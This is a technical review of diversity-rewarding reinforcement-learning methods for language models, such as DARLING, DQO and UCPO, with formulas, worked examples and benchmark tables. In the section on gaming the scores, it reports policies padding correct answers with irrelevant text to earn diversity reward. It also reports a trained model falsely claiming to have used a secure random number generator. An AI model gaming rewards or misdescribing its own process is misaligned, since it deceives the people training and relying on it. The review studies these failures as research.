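DARLING and DQO, two methods from September 2025, try to reward differences in meaning between responses. Counting distinct final answers misses differences in method, and counting distinct words treats rewordings of the same solution as different. For example, "Let x be the smaller number" and "call the lesser integer n" share almost no words, but they begin the same solution. DARLING uses a trained classifier to decide whether two responses are equivalent, while DQO turns each response into a vector and measures the volume that a group's vectors span.

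### A classifier for equivalent solutions

Li, Zhang and colleagues at Meta FAIR, Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins introduced DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning) in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025). They trained one classifier for open-ended writing and another for mathematics. For writing, they fine-tuned a small text encoder, ModernBERT-base, on 1,000 pairs of responses that people had labelled as equivalent or different. It matched the human labels on 78% of 100 further pairs.

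Li and colleagues trained the mathematics classifier without human labels. They collected solutions from eight models to problems in DeepScaleR, a mathematics training set, and asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct whether the solutions in each pair used different strategies. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B on Llama's labels. The resulting classifier matched Llama's labels on 89% of 200 held-out examples, but this doesn't measure how often a mathematician would agree. They had told Llama to label two solutions as different if they shared a general approach but differed in crucial intermediate steps, so the classifier draws finer distinctions than a count of methods would.

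Li and colleagues preferred a small classifier because asking a large language model to judge responses throughout training takes too much computation. (The next section covers a method that does use a language-model judge.)

### From clusters to rewards

During training, responses that the classifier judges equivalent form a cluster. The diversity of response i in a group of n is the share of the other responses that lie outside its cluster:

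Div_i = (number of responses outside i's cluster) / (n − 1)

DARLING multiplies this by the ordinary reward:

reward_i = r_i × Div_i

The advantage is this reward minus the group's mean. Li and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it magnifies noise when the rewards come from a reward model, a network that scores quality.

Here is a group of eight with five correct responses. The last column shows the advantages if correctness alone set the reward, again without the division:

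| Responses | Cluster size | Diversity | Reward | Advantage, DARLING | Advantage, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, algebra | 5 | 3/7 | 0.43 | +0.11 each | +0.375 each |
| 1 wrong, algebra | 5 | 3/7 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.625 |
| 1 correct, enumeration | 2 | 6/7 | 0.86 | +0.54 | +0.375 |
| 1 wrong, enumeration | 2 | 6/7 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.625 |
| 1 wrong, geometry | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.625 |

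The correct enumeration gets five times the credit of each algebra solution, and more than all four algebra solutions combined (+0.43). This offsets the extra credit that common solutions get by appearing several times in a group.

DARLING clusters wrong responses along with correct ones, so a lone correct response can go unrewarded. If all eight attempts at a hard problem use algebra and only one is correct, every diversity score is 0 and the correct attempt gets an advantage of 0, whereas GRPO would give it +2.65. If all eight are correct and seven use algebra, DARLING gives each algebra solution an advantage of −0.11 and the solution that uses another method +0.75. A group with no correct response produces no update, as under GRPO.

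### Multiplying and adding

Li and colleagues multiply the quality and diversity scores because adding them would require a weight to balance their scales. They compared the two methods on open-ended chat prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses with a reference, the length-adjusted win rate was 55.2% with multiplication, 53.2% with addition and 48.7% with quality alone. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, multiplication scored 68.8% and addition 69.2%, a difference well within the error bars. On these tasks, the choice is therefore mostly a matter of convenience. They did not repeat the comparison in mathematics, where the choice should matter more because a sum, unlike a product, rewards unusual wrong answers.

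GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that the product can rank a varied policy with low accuracy above a more accurate one. Suppose every correct solution to a problem uses the same method and every wrong response uses some other method. A policy with success probability p then earns an average reward of p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero for a policy that always succeeds.

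The actual update is less perverse than the objective. It credits each response with its own reward and mostly ignores how that response changes the diversity scores of the others. In this example, apart from a small correction from the subtracted mean, the expected update is

(1 − p) × gradient of p

which is half the gradient of pass@2. Accuracy keeps rising, only more slowly as p grows. On problems like this one, DARLING is therefore close to a mild form of pass@k training.

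GX-Chen and colleagues propose drawing several reward functions at random and, for each one, rewarding the best response in a set. Suppose there are two acceptable solutions, and two equally likely reward functions that each accept a different one. With two samples, a policy that always writes the same solution has an expected best reward of 0.5, while one that splits evenly between the two gets 0.75. They prove that the even split is the unique optimum in such cases. The method replaces the diversity score with a distribution over reward functions, which someone still has to choose.

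### Competition mathematics

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on 10,000 DeepScaleR problems for ten epochs, with eight responses per problem, an answer checker as the verifier and no KL penalty. They tested on OlympiadBench, which has 675 questions, and on three 2025 competitions with 30 questions each (AIME, HMMT and BRUMO). They drew 256 responses to every question. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@128, in percent:

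| Model and test | Base model | GRPO | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, OlympiadBench | 33.3 / 71.1 | 42.3 / 70.4 | 45.5 / 74.4 |
| 4B, AIME | 8.2 / 47.4 | 19.5 / 53.3 | 20.1 / 62.3 |
| 4B, BRUMO | 16.7 / 55.1 | 24.7 / 63.2 | 31.7 / 68.3 |
| 4B, HMMT | 3.3 / 27.1 | 7.1 / 26.7 | 10.3 / 39.2 |
| 4B, average | 15.4 / 50.2 | 23.4 / 53.4 | 26.9 / 61.0 |
| 14B, OlympiadBench | 41.3 / 73.8 | 51.8 / 71.6 | 57.6 / 76.4 |
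| 14B, AIME | 12.2 / 53.9 | 25.9 / 60.6 | 26.5 / 71.3 |
| 14B, BRUMO | 20.6 / 60.9 | 40.4 / 73.5 | 43.3 / 82.5 |
| 14B, HMMT | 3.1 / 32.8 | 10.9 / 34.4 | 17.2 / 50.4 |
| 14B, average | 19.3 / 55.3 | 32.2 / 60.0 | 36.1 / 70.2 |

GRPO ended below the base model's pass@128 on OlympiadBench at both sizes and on HMMT at 4B. DARLING ended above the base model in all eight comparisons, by an average of 10.9 points at 4B and 14.8 at 14B. Its lead over GRPO also grew with the number of attempts; at 14B, it rose from 4.9 points at pass@8 to 10.2 at pass@128.

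Some of Li and colleagues' figures conflict. They state in the text that the 14B model's pass@1 gain over GRPO is 1.90 points, but their results on the four tests average to a gain of 3.9. They also report two different pass@1 scores for the 4B base model on each of OlympiadBench and HMMT. Neither conflict changes the direction of the result.

They then replaced the classifier with a lexical measure, the share of a response's 4-grams (runs of four tokens) that appear in no other response in the group. On the 4B model, this gave an average pass@1 of 22.5%, slightly below GRPO's, and a pass@128 of 54.5%, which erased almost all of DARLING's gain in coverage. On the chat prompts, the lexical measure matched DARLING in judged quality, but it scored 3.59 to DARLING's 5.49 on NoveltyBench, which counts responses with different meanings.

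### Whether variety raised single-sample accuracy

Li and colleagues claim that rewarding diversity also improves quality, because it makes the policy explore more during training. Pass@1 rose in all eight mathematics comparisons. The gains on AIME were only about 0.6 points, and results on the three small competitions are noisy, but the gains on OlympiadBench, which has 675 questions, were 3.3 and 5.8 points. The improvement is probably real, although they report no error bars for these runs.

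It is less certain why DARLING raises pass@1. Removing the division by the standard deviation can't explain the gain, since that change alone moved GRPO's average pass@1 on the 4B model only from 23.4% to 23.5%. The lexical result shows that not just any measure of variety will work as a multiplier. But DARLING also changes how much weight training gives each problem. When most of a group solves a problem by one method, the diversity scores are low and the update is small, so problems the policy has already mastered get less weight. As earlier sections showed, this reweighting alone raised pass@1 on the ARC puzzles and in the MaxRL experiments.

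A simple control would separate the two effects by giving every correct response to a problem the average diversity score of that problem's correct responses. This would keep the weighting among problems but remove the preference for rare methods. Without this control, the experiments support the claim that DARLING raises single-sample accuracy, but not that a greater variety of methods is the reason.

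In creative writing judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an Elo rating of 659 after GRPO and 905 after DARLING. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a rating of 1,261 after GRPO and 1,531 after DARLING. The 8B model's NoveltyBench score fell from 5.28 to 2.08 after GRPO but was 5.49 after DARLING.

### The volume spanned by a group

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, developed DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization), which needs no trained classifier. A general-purpose encoder turns each response into an embedding, a vector of length 1 whose direction is meant to reflect the response's meaning. The dot products of these vectors form a similarity matrix L, and its determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two responses with similarity s, the matrix has 1 on the diagonal and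 s elsewhere, so

det L = 1 − s²

If s = 0.9, the two vectors span a thin parallelogram with a squared area of 0.19. The squared area is 0.96 if s = 0.2 and zero if the two responses are identical.

The usual alternative, average pairwise distance, can be high even when responses fall into only two distant clusters. For example, if four responses form two identical pairs at right angles to each other, four of the six pairwise distances are large, but the determinant is zero because the vectors span only two dimensions. Chen and colleagues tested this by training a model to recommend a city to visit and sampling it 100 times. After GRPO, it recommended Tokyo 97 times. After training on pairwise distance, it recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. After training on the determinant, it recommended eleven cities, although Budapest, Chiang Mai and New Orleans still made up 86 of the recommendations.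 DARLING's score is also a pairwise average, but it treats all clusters as equally far apart, so two distant clusters can't score higher than many different ones.

DQO adds α times the logarithm of the determinant to the group's total reward. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, Chen and colleagues first add the identity matrix I to L. To reduce noise, they also subtract the value that the group would have without the response:

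bonus of response i = α × log [det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)]

Here L₋ᵢ is the similarity matrix without response i. For two responses, the ratio is (4 − s²)/2. With α = 1, each response gets a bonus of 0.47 if s = 0.9 and 0.68 if s = 0.2. The bonus does not depend on correctness, so an unusual wrong response earns it too.

Chen and colleagues show that if the KL penalty has the same strength as α and the added identity matrix is left out, the objective's ideal policy would choose groups of responses with probability proportional to a determinant of their rescaled embeddings. The direction of each embedding depends on the response's meaning, and its length increases with the reward. Two responses therefore span a large area only if both have high rewards and they differ in meaning.

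### DQO on word problems

The reasoning experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, with four responses per problem. A reward model supplied the quality score in place of a verifier, for reasons explained below. In percent:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| GRPO with an entropy term | 77.0 | 92.6 |
| DQO, α = 1 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| DQO, α = 2 | 76.7 | 92.7 |
| DQO, α = 5 | 77.7 | 93.3 |
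| DQO, α = 2, identity matrix × 0.1 | 63.5 | 91.3 |

DQO raised pass@10 over GRPO in every setting tested and had little effect on pass@1, except in the last row. But at its default strength of α = 1, it did no better than the entropy term, which needs no embeddings. Chen and colleagues prefer DQO because the entropy term lowered quality on Dolly, a set of general instructions. The unlikeliness reward of He and colleagues reached a pass@10 of only 80.4% on GSM8K, another poor result for it outside Lean.

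The last row shows why the added identity matrix matters. Reducing it to a tenth penalizes near-duplicates much more heavily, and the policy's outputs became more varied at the expense of 13 points of single-sample accuracy. The experiment is weak evidence on coverage because it tests one small model on an easy benchmark, stops at ten attempts and omits the base model's scores.

### How policies game the scores

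Both groups saw policies earn diversity reward with text unrelated to the problem. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, the DQO policy learned to secure that reward by solving the problem first, then write something irrelevant. In one example, it correctly counted a girl's coins and then turned to an unrelated question about sums of powers of 5. With the 4-gram reward, Li and colleagues found responses that switched language or added reflections after the answer. In one, the policy solved a geometry problem, then described what it had learned and rated the problem's difficulty.

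Chen and colleagues tried to stop the padding by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between prompt and response. The policy then padded its responses with material related to the prompt. For example, after working out how long Bobby spends on lunch and breaks, it added and solved a second problem about walking Bobby's dog. They therefore switched to a reward model that scores the whole response. They acknowledge that this limits DQO in reasoning, where most training relies on checking the final answer. Neither paper reports cutting each response off at its first final answer before measuring diversity, which seems the simplest defence.

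DARLING multiplies quality by diversity, so a wrong response gets no reward however unusual it is. A correct response could still gain reward from padding. *DIVER*, a method from *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), also gives its diversity reward only to correct solutions, and caps it. For open-ended tasks, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives diversity credit only to responses above a quality threshold set for each prompt, and subtracts penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. These penalties target known ways of gaming the reward and may miss others.

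In *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) keep the determinant but hold the total reward fixed. Their method, GCPO, measures the volume spanned by only the correct responses and divides the group's reward among them by Shapley value, each response's average contribution to that volume over all the orders in which the responses could be added. Suppose four responses are correct, three with identical embeddings and one at right angles to them. With the volume term at strength 1, the shares before rescaling are (log 4)/3 ≈ 0.46 for each of the three and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for the fourth. Rescaling to keep the total at 4 gives rewards of 0.89 and 1.33.

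GCPO scored an average of 35.3% on five mathematics tests with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 32.9% for DQO. The comparison comes from GCPO's own paper and probably used the answer-only reward that DQO's developers had found easy to game. Fixing the total credit removes the incentive to trade correctness for variety. It doesn't stop padding, since a correct response that ends in irrelevant text can still count as different and take credit from the others.

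Embeddings are another weakness, because the determinant rewards any unused direction in the embedding space, whether it reflects a new method or an odd format. Chen and colleagues found similar GSM8K results with three encoders, but all three were general-purpose models, which might miss the same differences between solutions. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) reports that MiniLM, DQO's default encoder, blurs structural differences between GSM8K solutions that a larger encoder detects. *SetPO* (2026) has the same problem because it uses embeddings to reward responses with few close neighbours.

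Embeddings are also a doubtful standard for validating other measures. *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) rewards phrases that mark a change of approach, which a policy could insert without changing anything else. The paper defends this measure with a rank correlation of 0.57 between the phrase count and an embedding-based score. That correlation is only moderate, so many of the phrases could still mark no real change.

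For DARLING, the corresponding risk is classifier error. A group of eight contains 28 pairs, so with 89% accuracy and independent errors, about three judgements per group would be wrong. Some would contradict each other, for instance if A matches B and B matches C but A does not match C, and Li and colleagues do not describe how they form clusters in such cases. A policy can learn to produce text that the classifier wrongly labels as different. After DARLING training, the 70B Llama model recommended the same wallet shop twice in four attempts but gave different reasons, which Li and colleagues count as meaningful variety. When asked to pick a number, it twice picked 53 and claimed to have used a secure random number generator.

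The DARLING paper reports no test of the mathematics classifier on the trained policy's own solutions, so its experiments don't show how much strategy diversity DARLING preserves. The coverage gains are more reliable evidence because the answer checker measures them without using the classifier. In a setting without such a check, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) rewarded conversing models for moving away from their own and each other's recent output. Measured diversity increased, but the training did not maintain variety without producing degenerate output.

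## Spreading credit over correct solutions: Uniqueness-Aware RL and Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization

DARLING and DQO reward a response for differing in meaning from the rest of its group. Two methods from 2026 address the narrower question of how to divide credit among the correct responses to one problem. Uniqueness-Aware RL (January) gives a correct response more credit if few others in the group use the same strategy. Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization, or UCPO (May), aims to make every correct solution equally likely.

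### Why the reward does not favour variety

Suppose a problem has two equally short and clear correct solutions, one algebraic and one by enumeration. A policy that produces each with probability 0.4 has an expected reward of 0.8. A policy that produces the algebraic one with probability 0.79 and the enumeration with probability 0.01 has the same expected reward and the same pass@k for every k.

Lochab and colleagues prove that, in general, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, whether it always writes the same solution or divides its probability evenly among the correct ones. The expected reward on a problem is the total probability of its correct responses, so every such policy reaches the maximum of 1. GRPO likewise doesn't favor one of these policies over another, because it gives every correct response in a group the same advantage and makes no update when the whole group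 is correct.

### How chance leads to collapse

If nothing else were at work, the two solutions' shares would simply wander. Lochab and colleagues argue that sampling drives them apart. Start with probabilities of 0.4 for each correct solution and 0.2 for a wrong answer. A group of eight contains unequal numbers of the two solutions 84% of the time. Suppose it contains five by algebra, two by enumeration and one failure, and that each response has its own adjustable score. With a step size of 0.1, one GRPO update gives:

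| | Probability before | Copies | Total push on its score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.40 | 5 | +1.89 | 0.45 |
| Enumeration | 0.40 | 2 | +0.76 | 0.40 |
| Wrong answer | 0.20 | 1 | −2.65 | 0.14 |

Algebra is now ahead, so the next group will probably contain more of it. For two correct solutions with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in log(π₁/π₂) is

η × A₊ × G × (π₁ − π₂)

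where η is the step size, A₊ the advantage of a correct response and G the group size. The change is zero when the solutions are equally likely and positive once the first is ahead. A solution that becomes very rare then stops appearing. At a probability of 0.001, it turns up in only 0.8% of groups of eight, and it loses probability whenever the sampled solutions gain. This is the repetition effect that an earlier section used to explain rank bias in Lean proofs, extended over many updates.

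They conclude that the gap widens faster and faster, but this holds only while A₊ stays constant. A₊ shrinks as the policy improves. In large groups, it is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 0.10 at 99%. The drift therefore continues but slows down on problems that the policy already solves almost every time.

In a small simulation of this process, a policy chose among 20 outputs, three of them correct, and trained with GRPO for 300 steps in five runs from each starting point. When the correct outputs' initial probabilities were in the ratio 4:2:1, the first came to dominate in every run. When their initial probabilities were equal, one still came to dominate every time, but which one varied (the first in three runs and each of the others in one). *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) likewise models training as a flow of probability that can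 collapse onto a few redundant strategies within the correct set.

The simulation updates the policy 300 times on a single problem. In the language model experiments of Lochab and colleagues, training made two passes through the data, so each problem supplied only two groups. Two updates can hardly eliminate a solution this way. The collapse would have to happen across problems, so that solving one with algebra made the model more likely to use algebra on the next. That is plausible because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

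### Credit according to strategy

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, counter the repetition effect by dividing a response's advantage according to how many others share its strategy. A language model acts as judge and sorts all the responses in a group into clusters. For the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two solutions that apply the quadratic formula but simplify it differently belong together, while a solution by factoring forms its own cluster. The advantage is

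A_i = (1 / f_i^α) × (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation)

Here f_i is the number of responses in the cluster, including response i itself, and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the method is ordinary GRPO.

The next table uses the same group as the DARLING example, with five correct responses out of eight, four of them by algebra:

| Responses | Cluster size | GRPO | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
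| 4 correct, algebra | 5 | +0.77 each | +0.35 each | +0.15 each |
| 1 wrong, algebra | 5 | −1.29 | −0.58 | −0.26 |
| 1 correct, enumeration | 2 | +0.77 | +0.55 | +0.39 |
| 1 wrong, enumeration | 2 | −1.29 | −0.91 | −0.65 |
| 1 wrong, geometry | 1 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −1.29 |

At α = 1, the correct enumeration gets 2.5 times the credit of each correct algebra solution. If none of the wrong responses had used algebra or enumeration, the four algebra solutions would get +0.19 each and the enumeration +0.77, so both strategies would receive the same total.

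The cluster weight also multiplies the negative advantages of wrong responses. The method penalizes the failed geometry attempt five times as much as the failed algebra attempt, so it discourages failed strategies more when they are unusual. EDAS, from Liu and colleagues, instead softens the penalty for rare wrong answers. Hu and colleagues don't test a version that weights only correct responses, and they don't report the value of α they used.

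The weighting also weakens the signal on some hard problems. If all eight responses use algebra and one succeeds, GRPO gives the success an advantage of +2.65, while Uniqueness-Aware RL with α = 1 gives it only +0.33. DARLING would give it none. A rare strategy also gets no support on problems the policy always solves.

### The judge's cost and reliability

The judge is a larger model from the same family as the policy, for example Qwen2.5-72B for a 7B policy. It receives the problem and all eight responses in one prompt, which instructs it to separate solutions only if their overall strategies are completely different. This standard is coarser than that of DARLING's classifier. An OpenAI model then uses two further prompts to convert the judge's written answer into a list of cluster numbers.

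Hu and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but do not measure it, and it could be large. They allow Qwen3-8B to generate up to 20,480 tokens per response, so the judge could have to process about 164,000 tokens for a group of eight responses to one problem.

They also acknowledge that the judge may cluster solutions wrongly, but report no comparison with human judgements. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) uses a more careful procedure to evaluate models. GPT-5.2 proposed four approaches to each MATH problem, and Qwen3-4B tried to solve it with each. The researchers kept only the 469 problems on which at least three distinct approaches succeeded. GPT-5.2 then clustered the correct solutions, and the researchers repeated the judging with Claude Sonnet 5 in case the results depended on one judge.

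Filtering problems this way would also matter in training. One of the training examples Hu and colleagues give is finding the greatest common divisor of 10,293 and 29,384, which leaves little room for different strategies. If the judge still assigns solutions to such a problem to different strategies, the extra credit rewards unimportant differences.

### Uniqueness-Aware RL in three subjects

Hu and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and medical diagnosis. The mathematics tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 856 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert questions. The other tests were 236 physics competition problems and 897 clinical cases. In medicine, a language model also judged whether a diagnosis was correct.

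They summarise each pass@k curve by its average height from k = 1 to k = K. For Qwen2.5-7B, each cell gives this average up to K = 64 and then up to K = 256, in percent:

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Uniqueness-Aware RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 13.1 / 30.2 | 11.6 / 27.3 | 16.0 / 33.5 |
| HLE, mathematics | 11.2 / 29.1 | 11.2 / 27.3 | 13.8 / 29.1 |
| Physics | 21.2 / 32.2 | 22.8 / 30.4 | 23.6 / 34.7 |
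| Medicine | 55.5 / 68.2 | 56.0 / 68.6 | 56.4 / 69.0 |

Uniqueness-Aware RL beat GRPO in every cell, though only slightly in medicine. But averages over a whole curve can hide a crossing at the right-hand end. Combining the figures for K = 128 and K = 256 gives the curve's average height between them. On AIME, this is 39.6% for the untrained model, 36.1% for GRPO and 42.7% for Uniqueness-Aware RL. On HLE, it is 37.9%, 36.3% and 36.1%, so the untrained model had overtaken both trained ones. OLMo-3-7B shows the same pattern on HLE between 64 and 128 attempts, with 32.0% before training and 30.0% after. The method therefore restored coverage on AIME and in physics, but not on the hardest mathematics questions for two of the three models.

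The third model, Qwen3-8B, did stay ahead of its untrained version on HLE. There the method also beat DAPO and a method that concentrates updates on high-entropy tokens, but by only 0.3 to 1.6 points on this measure. The paper reports no error bars and does not compare the method with DARLING or pass@k training.

The claim that pass@1 does not suffer is hard to check because Hu and colleagues show pass@1 only as the left end of plotted curves. They say the method matches or beats the others at most numbers of attempts, which doesn't rule out a small loss at pass@1.

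The Uniqueness-Aware RL paper also measured strategy diversity directly. It collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems, merged those that shared a core idea, and counted how many of the resulting methods appeared among a model's correct solutions in 32 attempts. Qwen2.5 found the same number of methods before and after training on 16 problems, and more after training on the other four. On one geometry problem, the trained model found all five methods, compared with two before training.

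This evidence is encouraging but limited. The comparison leaves out GRPO, so it does not show that the cluster weights made the difference. It also doesn't control for the number of correct solutions. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) does, by drawing exactly eight correct solutions per problem from each model. On 441 MATH500 problems, its own exploration method, VEPO, still showed more strategy diversity than GRPO.

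### A uniform target

UCPO tries to specify what the reward leaves open. For one problem, Lochab and colleagues maximise

log Z − τ × KL(u ‖ q)

Z is the total probability of correct responses. The distribution q gives each correct response's share of Z under the policy, and u gives them all equal shares. The KL divergence is zero when q equals u and grows without limit as any correct response's share approaches zero. The first term is highest when the policy always answers correctly, and the second is highest when all correct responses are equally likely, so the only optimum is a policy that meets both conditions. Without the second term, the objective is the log-probability that MaxRL maximises.

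With two correct solutions, the divergence is 0.51 for a 90–10 split and 1.61 for a 99–1 split. At τ = 0.2, the 90–10 split lowers the objective as much as a drop in the success rate from 100% to 90%, and the 99–1 split lowers it as much as a drop from 100% to 72%.

The direction of the divergence matters when one solution is already rare. Minimising the reverse, KL(q ‖ u), would maximise the entropy of q, and each solution would influence the update in proportion to its current probability. When q is split 99–1 between two solutions, KL(u ‖ q) pushes the rare solution's score up about 11 times as hard as KL(q ‖ u) would.

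They give two reasons for dividing probability evenly among correct solutions. The first is robustness. If a change in conditions rules out as many as s of the m correct solutions, a uniform policy keeps at least 1 − s/m of its success probability, and no other policy can guarantee as much. For example, if one of two solutions is lost, an even division keeps 50%, while a 90–10 division keeps only 10% in the worst case.

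The other reason is that a small entropy bonus would also lead to a uniform policy. Their theorem claims that the optimal policy puts no probability on wrong outputs if the bonus is small enough, which is not quite right. With an entropy bonus of strength τ, the optimal probabilities are proportional to exp(reward/τ), so a wrong output always keeps some probability. At τ = 0.1, each correct output is about 22,000 times as likely as each wrong one. That makes errors rare with 20 possible outputs, but if wrong responses outnumbered correct ones by a million to one, the policy would fail 98% of the time. The policy still divides probability evenly among correct outputs, and the probability left on wrong ones strengthens their case for restricting the diversity term to correct responses.

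### From the objective to the update

UCPO takes the total advantage that GRPO gives to the c correct responses in a group and redistributes it:

advantage of correct response i = A₊ × [1 − τ + τ × c × v_i / (sum of v over the correct responses)]

The weight v_i is 1 divided by the policy's probability of writing response i. Wrong responses keep their GRPO advantages. Suppose five of eight responses are correct, where four are equally probable and the fifth is a quarter as probable as each of them. With τ = 0.2, the fifth gets an advantage of +1.01 and the other four correct responses get +0.72 each, while GRPO would give all five +0.77.

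Probabilities of whole responses differ far more than this. Two solutions of several hundred tokens can easily differ by 10 in log-probability, a factor of 22,000. The least probable correct response then receives almost all of the redistributed share, so it gets +1.39 and the other four get +0.62. In practice, UCPO probably works much like a fixed bonus for the least probable correct response in each group. That response will often be the longest, and Lochab and colleagues do not mention a length correction like ReCo's.

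UCPO's update is also weaker than its objective. In the earlier example of two solutions with separately adjustable scores, if algebra makes up 90% of the correct responses, GRPO gives it 90% of the positive credit on average and gives enumeration 10%. UCPO with τ = 0.2 changes this split to about 82% and 18%. Algebra's score still rises faster, so the gap keeps widening, only a fifth more slowly. The objective as written would start to close the gap once the policy solved the problem more than 80% of the time, but when every response in a group is correct, GRPO assigns no advantage for UCPO to redistribute. In the simulation, UCPO kept the three correct outputs close to even, so those runs presumably used a larger τ or a different form of the update.

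### UCPO on competition mathematics

Lochab and colleagues trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, along with Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 competition problems with eight responses each. They compared UCPO with GRPO and five methods meant to preserve diversity. These include the pass@k training of Chen and colleagues, F-GRPO, which reduces updates on easy problems, and an advantage bonus based on entropy. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@64, averaged over five benchmarks, in percent:

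| Training | Distilled 1.5B | Distilled 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 |
| Pass@k training | 35.1 / 77.9 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 28.8 / 71.1 |
| F-GRPO | 39.1 / 77.4 | 46.7 / 81.2 | 31.8 / 71.6 |
| Entropy-based bonus | 40.1 / 75.5 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 32.1 / 72.4 |
| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO had the highest pass@64 for all three models, 3.5 to 4.8 points above GRPO. Its pass@1 was about the same as GRPO's on the two larger models and 2 points lower on the smallest. Pass@k training lowered pass@1 by 4.7 to 6.7 points, much more than Chen and colleagues found in their own experiments.

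Some of UCPO's leads are too small to mean much. On the distilled 7B model it beat the entropy-based bonus by 0.2 points at pass@64, and its largest gain over GRPO, from 70% to 80% on AIME 2024, is a difference of three problems. The paper reports no repeated runs. The table omits the untrained models, and a separate plot that shows the untrained Qwen2.5-7B above GRPO at large k does not include UCPO, so the paper does not show whether UCPO restores coverage.

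On the smallest model, UCPO had a higher pass@64 than GRPO with the weaker penalty but a lower one with the stronger penalty. Averaged over four benchmarks, pass@64 was 81.9% with GRPO, 84.5% with UCPO at τ = 0.2 and 80.9% at τ = 0.5. Lochab and colleagues attribute the fall at 0.5 to large, noisy weights on improbable responses. They chose 0.2 because it gave the best pass@64 on these same benchmarks, which probably makes UCPO look slightly better than it would on new tests.

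Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization measures diversity as the share of formulas in a correct solution that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. This share averaged 0.182 after GRPO, 0.187 after pass@k training and 0.215 after UCPO. The paper interprets the increase as a recovery of distinct lines of reasoning, but writing the same equation in another form also raises the score, so the measure can't show whether solutions differ in method or only in notation.

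### When an even division helps

Lochab and colleagues describe pass@k as capturing coverage over distinct correct solutions, but it only requires that at least one of the k responses be correct. Dividing responses evenly among solution methods can therefore only improve pass@k through problems on which some of those methods fail.

Imagine a set of problems that look alike to the policy. Algebra can solve 70% of them and only enumeration can solve the rest. The right method succeeds four times in five and the wrong one never does:

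| Share of attempts by algebra | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 70% |
| 90% | 53% | 85% |
| 70% | 46% | 97% |
| 50% | 40% | 98% |

Keeping the second method in use is very valuable to someone who can check eight attempts, but most of that value comes well before the split is even. The last step, from 70–30 to 50–50, lowers pass@1 by 6 points and raises pass@8 by about 2. This supports a minimum share for rare methods more than it supports a uniform target.

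Even when both methods can solve a problem, one may be more reliable. Suppose algebra succeeds in 80% of attempts and enumeration in 50%. To produce correct solutions of both kinds equally often, the policy would have to attempt enumeration 62% of the time, and its success rate would fall from the 80% it could get with algebra alone to 62%. This trade-off does not appear in the UCPO theorem because a perfect policy would not face it.

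Correct solutions can also differ in length and clarity. If one takes 200 tokens and another takes 3,000, splitting probability evenly between them makes the average response eight times as long as the short one. A student who asks for one explanation is better off always getting the clearest solution. An even split is more useful during training, or when a program checks many attempts and nobody reads them.

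### Correct answers with unsound reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer will accept some bad reasoning, and a reward for rarity may favour it. In a blinded audit, *The Illusion of Diversity* found that about 93% of correct-answer solutions were logically sound, both after GRPO and after VEPO. If the other 7% all formed clusters of one while sound solutions came in clusters of four, Uniqueness-Aware RL with α = 1 would give 23% of the positive credit to unsound solutions. Real clusters would rarely divide so neatly, and VEPO's result shows that more variety need not mean worse reasoning. However, the audit is only weak evidence about this risk, because VEPO does not multiply credit by cluster rarity.

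In the appendix of Hu and colleagues, for example, one of the reference solutions to an AIME 2024 geometry problem gives the length of a tangent to a circle as R/cos A, about 11.4. The correct length is R tan A, about 10.2. The solution still ends with the right answer, 113, so an answer checker would accept it. Their physics training data also includes a request to prove that a dot product is zero, for which the verifier checks only for the answer 0.

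### What counts as a different solution

When Lochab and colleagues explain collapse, they treat a solution as a cluster of responses that share a reasoning strategy, but the UCPO update treats every distinct text as a separate solution. These definitions can lead to very different targets. If algebra can be written in 1,000 ways and enumeration in 10, a policy that is uniform over texts uses algebra 99% of the time. If algebra then stopped working, that policy would keep 1% of its success probability, while a policy that is uniform over strategies would keep half.

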